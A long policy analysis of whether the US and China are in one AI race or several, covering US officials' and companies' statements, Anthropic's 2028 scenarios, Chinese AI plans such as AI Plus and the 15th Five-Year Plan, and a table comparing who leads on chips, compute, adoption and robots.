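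The two sides disagree about whether the United States benefits when Chinese data centres use American chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models in one year on American hardware. On Sacks's view, this is close to total victory in one layer of the stack, and it gives the United States influence over companies that would find it costly to switch. AI Frontiers treats the same figure as evidence that American companies are supplying their competitors.

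Chhabra thinks China would not stay a customer. He told the senators that Beijing will accept American technology only until it can make everything itself, and that chip sales would give it time to get there. He supports exporting the American stack, but only as a package of American models running on American chips in American data centres. By that standard, Nvidia could gain market share in China while the United States lost ground. If he is right, the influence Sacks hopes for would be temporary, although a few years of it could still be useful.

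Commercial pressure also helped shift policy. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and were looking abroad for growth.

### What Bessent and Trump said in September 2026

The market-share view has not replaced the older one within the Trump administration. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Breitbart News event in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He added that if China "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter", according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he thought missile defences and American military capabilities wouldn't matter either.

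Taken literally, Bessent's comments describe a decisive strategic advantage, because losing market share would hurt American companies but would not make the defence budget irrelevant. Neither report mentions how AI would make it irrelevant. Bloomberg read his comments as aimed at Americans who oppose large data centres near their homes, so he may have been choosing the strongest available argument for building them.

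On 13 September, the day after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, Trump said at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was leading China in AI. He added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) also quotes a second version from his remarks to reporters, "whoever wins with AI wins". The next day, Trump repeated the phrase in capital letters on his social network, Truth Social.

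Trump did not define winning. The phrase suggests enormous stakes, but he doesn't seem to expect the kind of AI that would create them. In a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 14 September, he called the fears about AI "a hoax" and said robots would not be taking over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The stakes could still be enormous, since AI could in principle decide wars while doing as it was told, but the slogan more likely means only that America should stay ahead.

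Other members of Trump's circle sounded less alarmed about losing. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He probably would not have said that if he believed a few months' delay could give China permanent dominance. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, called the steps Amodei was advising "pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*.

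### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Four months before Amodei's call to slow down, his company published the fullest recent American case for staying ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), released on 14 May, describes two versions of the world in 2028, by which time the company expects "transformative" AI, comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones at the time of publication. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thinks the United States and its allies may be able to lock one in if they act soon. Aschenbrenner had hoped for a lead of two years, the top of that range.

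The plan depends on compute, because Anthropic regards Chinese researchers as world-class and thinks that a shortage of chips holds them back. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories still stay close because they smuggle chips, rent banned ones in foreign data centres and distil American models. It argues that if the United States stopped all this, the gap in models would start to reflect the gap in chips, and would then widen further because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, discover better algorithms and train models that help to build their successors.

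In the good scenario, Washington closes these loopholes. American laboratories release models in 2028 that China can't match until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. More countries adopt American AI, which enlarges the coalition and so strengthens the lead. Chinese AI companies sell mainly to a small group of autocracies. The United States also gains leverage to persuade Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

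In the bad scenario, Chinese models are still slightly worse than American ones and a few months behind, although Anthropic's introduction warns that Chinese companies might overtake America. China does well anyway because it puts AI to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across much of the world, with older chips and cheap models that are good enough for most customers. Chinese military hackers get into more critical infrastructure, and democracies have no security advantage "despite having developed the technology first". Because the scenario has the United States reaching transformative AI first and still losing much of the benefit, Anthropic cannot hold the single-race view in its pure form.

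Anthropic accordingly divides the competition into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips, models and services the world economy runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic transition.

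Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the capabilities of frontier models to cause the largest geopolitical changes and to drive adoption and sales. But it says that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", since a country could make up for weaker models by using them better. It also warns that calling the competition a "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line", and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

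This is a change from Anthropic's earlier statements. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic said that democracies must lead in AI and gave equal weight to the technology's security risks and to economic disruption, but it did not divide the competition into separate contests. By December, Chhabra was telling the Senate about three contests, over the frontier, global diffusion and adoption, and warning that America could "sprint ahead" in building models and still "lose the marathon". He argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that export controls help in all three, because the chips that train a frontier model can also serve customers. Anthropic's main recommendation has nevertheless stayed much the same.

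The warning about finish lines also changes less than it appears to. Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and describes a lead that keeps reinforcing itself. If an advantage gained by 2028 is very hard to reverse, 2028 works much like a finish line, even if the competition formally continues. Unlike in Aschenbrenner's account, the leader in Anthropic's account still has to turn better models into widely used products and effective defences.

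Anthropic's choice of scenarios also makes the case for controls look stronger than it is. In both, the outcome depends mainly on what Washington does. Anthropic includes no scenario in which China keeps up despite tighter American controls, or in which a democracy gets the long lead and then abuses it. It does consider whether controls might speed up China's chip industry, but finds little evidence of this.

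Anthropic argues that a long lead would help safety because companies in a close race with China will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. But American laboratories also compete with each other, so Anthropic would still face pressure from OpenAI even with a two-year lead over DeepSeek.

### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In its March 2025 response to the government's request for suggestions for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", the date in China's 2017 plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's submission alongside those from Google, which wrote that policy would decide a "global AI competition", and Anthropic, which also pointed to China's progress.

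Like Anthropic, OpenAI presents the competition as one between democratic and authoritarian AI, but its policy requests are less closely tied to China. Anthropic asks the government to stop specific practices that it claims keep Chinese laboratories competitive, such as chip smuggling and distillation. Researchers can check whether those practices matter and whether stopping them would work. OpenAI used the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data, all of which would benefit the company even if China had no AI industry.

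Such an argument can be partly right, as in OpenAI's copyright request. The company warned that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, then "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI" (also quoted in The Wire China). Having to license books and newspapers would put American companies at some disadvantage, but they might only have to pay publishers, which is much less serious than losing to China.

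Anthropic would also benefit from what it requests. Distillation lets competitors copy its product cheaply, and tighter chip controls would hold back several of them. A company can defend almost any policy by saying that America must beat China, and OpenAI's submission is a clearer example of this than Anthropic's.

### The charge that the industry invented the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, makes the best-known version of this charge in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the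 threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. He also worked with Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a Transformer journalist on a paper about how the industry has used the story, and Transformer based its article on that paper.

There is plenty of evidence that the story helps the people who tell it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works".

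Arguments against AI regulation can present China as having either too few rules or too many. Companies often warn that American rules would let a less restricted China pull ahead. But in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses, one speaker cautioned against adopting regulations like China's.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A well-known example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, which would have justified a much larger American force. By late 1961, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The comparison suits companies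 whose claims about AI depend on models that outsiders can't examine, but it is limited because the Soviet Union did have missiles and went on to build many more.

People with an interest in a claim can still be right about it. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says that Amodei can have investors to satisfy and still care about other things, and that he called for safety regulation long before he had any power to impose it. Anthropic also gave up some business in September 2025 when, according to Chhabra, it barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models anywhere in the world. This is some evidence of sincerity, although the ban also makes distillation harder.

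Commercial interest also explains some American views much better than others. It explains the general claim about beating China well, and Nvidia's case for exports at least as well. It explains the AGI race under Biden less well, because that race owed a good deal to officials and researchers who feared catastrophe and had no AI product to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded two of the think tanks that shaped their thinking, CSET and RAND. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the charge against the industry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, finds that the cold war framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh's phrase "US-associated actors" covers them, but the narrower charge against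 companies does not.

Some people may also have chosen a policy first and used the idea of a race to justify it afterwards. In *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a June 2026 Brookings podcast, one participant describes the race as more of a "rationalization of policy" in the United States than the motive for most of that policy, but accepts that some people on both sides sincerely believe in the race.

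The industry's motives are therefore a reason to check its claims, some of which are better supported than others. OpenAI's 2030 date has a basis in a published Chinese plan, though that plan aimed for leadership in AI generally and not for AGI. Altman's claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" had no such support, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still saw no sign of such a project eight years later.

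## What China's government says it wants from AI

OpenAI's 2030 date comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. It aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Much of the plan is about using AI in factories, hospitals, cities and the armed forces, and later documents have kept that emphasis. China's leaders describe AI as an international contest, but they expect to win it largely by putting AI to use, and their published plans contain very little about human-level machines.

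### The 2017 plan and Xi's two study sessions

The State Council wanted Chinese AI to keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies by 2025. It set numerical targets only for the size of the industry, not for what the best AI system could do. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

The State Council told officials to follow the market and "remain oriented toward application", leaving companies to choose the technology. It admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It also expected AI to serve political ends by detecting changes in the public mood early and helping keep society stable, so surveillance was among the intended applications from the start.

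Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a Politburo study session in October 2018. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), experts lecture the party's top leaders at these sessions, and the published summaries show lower officials the leadership's priorities. Xi said AI had a "lead goose" effect, pulling other technologies along. He wanted China to control the core technologies itself, and listed uses for AI ranging from raising productivity to caring for the elderly.

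The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025, after ChatGPT and DeepSeek had appeared and the United States had restricted chip exports. Xi still wanted AI development to focus strongly on applications, but he put more weight on self-reliance. He called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, so that China could build its AI on a system it controlled, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also spoke of winning superiority in AI, language about as competitive as that of the American AI Action Plan. But nothing in the published summary suggests he expected the contest to end when somebody built a particular machine.

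### AI Plus

Four months later the State Council published its AI Plus "opinions", an official term for guidance to lower levels of government. The name AI Plus stands for AI plus a sector, as in "AI plus manufacturing", and copies the Internet Plus campaign of 2015. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Internet Plus mostly connected people, through apps, to things that already existed, such as meals and taxis. AI Plus aims to change how people do their work.

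The State Council named six fields:

- **Science and technology:** AI tools for research, including large models for particular sciences and even new methods for philosophy.
- **Industry:** AI in design, production and operations, as well as in farming and in services such as finance and logistics.
- **Consumption:** AI phones, connected cars, household robots and companion apps, which would give people more to buy.
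- **Livelihoods:** tutoring, help with medical diagnosis, and care for children and the elderly.
- **Governance:** public services, disaster warnings, policing and control of the internet.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source AI, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations in AI governance.

Eight more sections cover what these fields need, including data, chips, skilled people and money. The State Council asks for new model architectures and for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, so it is interested in advanced AI, but the opinions never mention AGI. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, takes this as a sign that applications are the party's top priority, because a plan of this rank directs scarce money, chips and talent. He allows that the public focus on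 applications could hide a separate AGI effort.

AI Plus is best known for its targets. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society". The State Council applies the 90% figure only to devices and agents, not to the economy as a whole, and does not explain what it is a percentage of.

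Chinese readers have had to guess what the government's AI adoption targets mean. China Electronics News (2025), an industry newspaper, counts connected cars, AI phones and smart home devices among the terminals. Geopolitechs assumes that the target means 70% of people. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the rates covered the six fields or the whole economy, and got different answers. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, found no guidance on how to measure the rates.

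How hard the target is to meet depends on what it counts. If it counts people with an AI phone, manufacturers could meet it by adding AI to new models and waiting for customers to replace their old ones. Reaching 70% by 2027 would be extraordinary if the target counts companies that have handed real work to AI agents. Sheehan calls the targets "borderline impossible", but thinks this hardly matters because their purpose is to show officials and companies where to put their effort. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, agrees that the targets are signals. She suggests judging the programme by output per worker in each industry, which would be more informative than a count of installed robots.

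### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026, AI Plus became part of China's main economic plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found 30, which would still be a large increase.

Three chapters of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, deal mainly with AI and data. They cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, then the spread of AI through the economy and government, and finally regulation. The clause about exploring paths towards general AI comes at the end of a sentence encouraging work on agents, robots and several other technologies. The next sentence treats applications as the main way to improve models. The chapters order the full implementation of AI Plus but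 omit its 70% and 90% targets and do not replace them.

Readers disagreed about how ambitious the plan was. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called its tone on AI "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasised a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to pursue global leadership. That pledge appears to come from a passage, translated by EUCLERA as "unconventional measures", that lists integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI needs the chips and the software but is not itself on the list. The plan's most urgent language is therefore about things China has trouble buying or making.

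The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for one year, does not mention AGI. It calls for faster adoption of smart terminals and agents and for large-scale commercial use of AI, according to Xinhua's *AI commercial application burgeoning all over China* (2026). Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

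### How a plan becomes action

AI Plus has no budget of its own and leaves most details to the regions. Sheehan describes such documents as the first half of a "call and response". The leadership announces a priority, and ministries, cities, universities and companies respond with projects, because officials who advance the priority can expect better evaluations and faster promotion. After the 2017 plan, a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Sheehan thinks that many such projects were wasteful but that the campaign as a whole sped up the industry.

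Ideas also reach national policy from the local level. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces almost a decade of local experiments before "AI plus" appeared in national policy.

Ministries then write narrower plans with numerical targets. The industry ministry did so within five months of the 2017 plan, as DigiChina's *Translation* of its three-year programme shows. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, moved faster in 2025, issuing an energy plan with the National Energy Administration (NEA) within weeks, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). Its targets for 2027 are at least five specialised models in deep use across power grids, coal, oil and gas, along with at least ten demonstration projects and about a hundred typical uses.

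The energy sector has already deployed dozens of specialised models, and the NEA has published a list of 51 high-value uses, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026). The target for the number of models looks easy to meet, but meeting it would be weak evidence that the grid has become more reliable or mines safer.

The state also influences companies through its purchasing and subsidies. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% price advantage when agencies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu AI, a model developer, adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final because, in practice, it had to in order to win large public contracts. According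 to Sun, officials don't need to order a company to use a particular chip when the incentives already favour that chip.

The government has set up more than 30 national pilot bases where companies unsure whether AI is worth the money can try out applications and share the results. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) describes one in the eastern city of Jinan that specialises in industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects for others to copy.

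### Where it breaks down

Many local governments can no longer afford to respond to the central government's calls, because their once-large income from selling public land has fallen. Sheehan cites figures from the research firm Rhodium Group that show government revenue dropping from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Some local governments have stopped paying staff and contractors or have invented fines to raise cash. The Five-Year Plan lists local government debt among the country's risks. Cities short of money can still announce AI projects, but they may struggle to pay for them. On the optimistic view, richer places such as Shanghai and Shenzhen could prove that an application works before companies elsewhere adopt it.

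Private money was also scarce when AI Plus appeared. Investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan blames a shrunken venture capital industry and investors made wary by several years of erratic policy. Arcesati adds that many AI companies struggle to make a profit. Financing has since improved. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told the DigiChina forum that major banks were increasing their lending to technology companies, some by around 30%, and that Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax had gone public. This weakens Sheehan's argument about private capital, although companies can still lose money for years after going public.

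Officials who do have money sometimes build the wrong things. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without checking whether the grid could power them or whether anyone would use them. The Five-Year Plan's call for "orderly" construction is an attempt to regain control.

Using AI well is also harder than joining Internet Plus was. A restaurant could sign up to a delivery app in an afternoon, but a factory that wants robots to make their own decisions may have to reorganise its production line and hire scarce engineers. The party has the most influence over state-owned companies, which aren't known for technical talent. Many of them rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. A few months later, the newsletter ChinAI, which Sheehan cites, called the results "shallow, narrow, and slow".

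### What officials reported in 2026

In July 2026 the NDRC announced that AI penetration in "key industries" had passed 80%, according to the Hong Kong financial site etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委* (2026). The following month Xinhua reported in the Korean-language *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용* (2026) that just over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million) had adopted AI.

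Both figures could be correct. The key industries may include little manufacturing, or the NDRC may count an industry as soon as some of its companies use AI. Neither figure measures smart terminals and agents, so the 80% does not mean that China has met its 2027 target early. Officials benefit from reporting a high number, and if nobody has precisely defined "penetration", they can do so without falsifying anything.

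Counts of "intelligent factories" give a better idea of depth. Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* reports more than 35,000 at the basic level by 2025, over 8,200 at the advanced level, over 500 at the next level and 15 at the highest. Simple automation is therefore common, but very few factories have gone as far as the government would like.

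China's AI industry has grown much faster than planned. Its core was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (2026). That is three times the 2017 plan's target for 2025 and already above its target for 2030, though some of the growth may come from companies relabelling older products as AI. In March 2026 the head of the NDRC said that AI-related industries, a wider category, would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). This is the same as the target in the 2017 plan.

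### Why diffusion suits the leadership

Xi wants "new quality productive forces" to drive the next decade of growth. Sheehan says the phrase means using new technology to get more output from the same labour and capital across China's industrial economy. The country's ageing population makes this more urgent, since fewer workers will each need to produce more. The State Council named ageing as a challenge in 2017, and AI Plus promotes AI agents for jobs that employers struggle to fill.

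But automation does not solve every problem the leadership has. The Five-Year Plan describes an economy with strong supply, weak demand and pressure on jobs and incomes. More efficient factories add to the supply, and workers who lose their jobs buy less. The State Council seems aware of this. AI Plus includes a sentence on assessing the risks to employment, which Sheehan had not seen before in such a senior document. That sentence followed protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan against robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu. In July 2026 the NDRC said it would prioritize automating dangerous, dirty, tiring and heavy work, where automation is least likely to cause resentment.

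Diffusion also builds on China's existing strengths. An NDRC essay from August 2025, translated by Backer (2025) in *Reflections on 石英*, lists the country's main advantages as a complete industrial system, a large market and many places to apply AI. The agency expects applications to improve the technology, which then makes more applications possible. For example, a robot maker near a customer's factory can find and fix faults quickly, even if its research began behind an American competitor's. An official textbook goes further and presents AI Plus as a remedy for China's weakness in basic theory and core technologies, according to Xinhua's *China moves forward with its "AI Plus" initiative* (2025). On this reasoning, diffusion is partly a way to catch up. The NDRC essay also calls AI Plus a means of seizing the "commanding heights" of global competition.

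The planning agency's comparison of AI with the steam engine and electricity, which Transformer reported, implies that rebuilding workplaces matters more than having the best model first. That view suits China, which has more factories than any other country but fewer advanced chips than the United States. Other Chinese writers make similar comparisons. Chen Xiaohong, an engineer who sits on China's top political advisory body, told China Daily (2026) that AI was the "new electricity" of the digital economy. In an article for the party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, which Backer also translates, the scholar Shi Ying places the "intelligent society" in a series with the ages of steam, electricity and the internet. Shi insists that AI will always be a tool in human hands.

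### How far the chip shortage forced this choice

China was planning to use AI across industries well before the main American chip controls of October 2022. It had a plan for this in 2016, translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, and the 2017 plan was also oriented towards applications. This is evidence against the view that Beijing praises diffusion because it cannot get enough chips for anything more ambitious. The early plans show that the leadership liked applications, but not that it would have put them ahead of frontier models if it had had plenty of chips. In 2016 nobody had to choose between spending tens of thousands of chips on one giant model and spending them on applications, because models of that size did not exist.

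The shortage has clearly affected how officials carry out the strategy. Schaefer sees the American controls as the reason the Five-Year Plan promotes pooling computing power and moving organisations to shared cloud services, since both get more work out of the same chips. Sun similarly argues that when compute is scarce, it makes sense for a developer such as DeepSeek to give its models away and compete on efficiency, which also suits the state.

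Yet diffusion also needs many chips. A developer trains a model once, but agents used by most of the population would need computing power every day, so a severe chip shortage would threaten the 90% target as well as any attempt to build AGI. However, weaker Chinese chips can run small models well enough for many jobs, while training a frontier model takes large clusters of the best chips available.

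What Beijing did when it could buy American chips is better evidence of what it wants. The United States Studies Centre reports that in 2025 the government told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, citing security concerns. When the Trump administration later approved sales of the more powerful H200, Arcesati saw signs of a compromise in which Chinese companies would use foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and others gradually took over the rest. A government that expected the first country with AGI to win everything within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could get. Beijing chose slower progress in exchange for independence later, though Washington had made independence look much more valuable by showing that it could stop the supply.

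## The case that there are several AI races, and who leads in each

Beijing's emphasis on applications makes the most sense if a country can gain a lot from AI without having the best model. Several American analysts think this is possible, and argue that Washington is putting too much effort into a single race. They disagree about how many races there are and how badly the United States is doing in them.

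### Three races, five races or a marathon

Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more out of scarce chips. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word. With sparse attention, a model compares each word with only some of the earlier ones. Quantization stores parameters less precisely, so going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they need. DeepSeek's V3.2, which uses sparse attention, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, and Chan thinks it probably did so with far less compute.

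Chinese companies give their models away to win adoption, and charge for support and cloud services. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, glasses, robots and phones. For example, ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps on its own. But Chinese phones of this kind have had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat.

Chan's three races describe what Chinese companies are already doing, so China unsurprisingly does well in them. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND, starts instead from what the US government needs. They count five races: building the most capable models, bringing AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, bringing it into the economy, supplying the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety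 that both countries should avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and is in a weaker position in the rest. They still worry about the frontier and want strict export controls, along with tax credits for factory robots, retraining for workers and cheaper AI infrastructure for developing countries.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as an "AI diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI. It attributes the single-race view to national security circles, which expect the contest to end within a few years. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) includes both a sprint and a marathon, but judges the marathon by net benefits, which are the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that adopted AI faster than its rival could still fall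 behind if the new systems kept failing.

Anthropic also sees several fronts, but it expects model capability to drive progress on the others, and the two views conflict on this point.

### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

The multiple-races view owes much of its theory to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that the largest gains from industrial revolutions come from general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity in many industries at once. Because these gains take decades to arrive, as they did with electricity, he thinks the country that spreads the technology most widely pulls ahead, even if another country invented it. The book challenges an older explanation, in which a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry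 and collecting the profits before others can copy it.

Ding uses the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914 to argue that dominating a new industry isn't enough to put a country ahead. Germany was stronger in science, and its chemical companies came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding credits American success largely to machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that manufacturers could make them interchangeable. American firms used these tools to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Europeans knew about the tools too, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, and they agreed on common standards for parts such as screw threads. This made it easier to carry a method from one industry to another.

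The case is suggestive, but the United States also had a huge domestic market, plenty of coal and millions of immigrants, and their effects are hard to separate from those of machine tools. AI could also be an exception if recursive self-improvement let the country with the best AI improve it faster than its rivals could spread theirs.

Someone who accepts Ding's theory could conclude that the United States is ahead in the contest that matters most. In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

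### Does the frontier leader win the other races too?

China's lead in factory robots does not by itself refute the single-race view. A supporter of that view can accept that there are five contests today and reply that the country that leads in AGI will win them all, because AGI will design the robots, run the factories and show companies how to use it. The races are separate only if leading at the frontier does not also win a country the others.

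How much a better model helps in a field depends partly on what holds that field back. It helps a lot where progress mainly needs ingenuity, and less where progress needs factories, patients for trials, or customers willing to change how they work. It also depends on how long the advantage lasts. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that companies and academics will make most discoveries using commercial models, and that these discoveries will reach America's rivals quickly. It calls dominating the frontier "essential but insufficient" because the government has only a short time to turn each advance into a lasting advantage.

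Robotics is probably China's strongest field, but leadership in frontier AI models could still matter a great deal there. Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026) reports that Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, thinks the industry is approaching its "ChatGPT moment" but still needs software breakthroughs. Stanford University's AI Index puts robots' success rate on real-world tasks at 12%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). If better software is what robots need, the laboratory with the best models might supply it.

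That laboratory would then need robots to run the software on, and China can build them cheaply and in quantity, so an American breakthrough could greatly increase sales of Chinese hardware. To win the whole field, American companies would have to keep the software to themselves and build up their own manufacturing before Chinese developers produced something comparable, and a lead of several months is too short for that.

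Drug discovery is harder to classify. A better model could propose promising molecules in days, but companies still have to test them in people, which usually takes years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A frontier model would save the most time if it could predict which drugs will fail, but it would need data on how drugs behave in the human body, and hospitals and drug companies hold much of that data. Still, a patent gives exclusive rights to whoever files first, so a six-month lead could be enough to secure the rights to many individual drugs, though not to dominate the industry.

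Hacking supports the single-race view much better. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the model could find vulnerabilities that had previously gone undetected. This ability comes largely from skill at coding, so the country with the best model is likely to lead in hacking for as long as it keeps that model to itself.

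In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general capability around March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a likely range of about 9 to 14 months. Even a temporary lead has some lasting defensive value, because repairs to software flaws are permanent. But defenders have to install the repairs, and the next model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

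These judgements assume AI that is about as capable as today's or somewhat more so. A superintelligence might overcome a shortage of factories by designing ones that largely build themselves, as Aschenbrenner expects. People who expect more capable AI, and expect it sooner, have less reason to treat the races as separate.

### Who leads on each measure

Figures are the latest available in late 2026, though some surveys and robot counts are one or two years older.

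| Measure | Leader | Size of lead | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of released models | United States | About 6 to 7 months | Fairly good, but leaves out unreleased models |
| Chip output, Nvidia against Huawei | United States | About 25 times | Good on direction, rough on size |
| Compute available to top laboratories | United States | About 16 times | Moderate, since rented and smuggled chips are hard to count |
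| Colossus 2 against Horinger | United States | About 14 times | Moderate, with a wide error range |
| Electricity generation | China | More than 2 times | Good data, but a weak guide to AI |
| Talent | United States by workplace, China by origin | Depends on the definition | Moderate |
| Cost per task | China often on price, unclear per finished task | No dependable figure | Poor |
| Open-weight downloads | China | Ahead in cumulative downloads | Poor guide to actual use |
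| AI adoption | Disputed | From 18 points for China to 11 for the United States | Poor |
| Factory robots in operation | China | About 5 times | Good count, but many use little AI |
| Self-driving taxis | Close | Depends on the date and measure | Moderate |

### The capability gap in months

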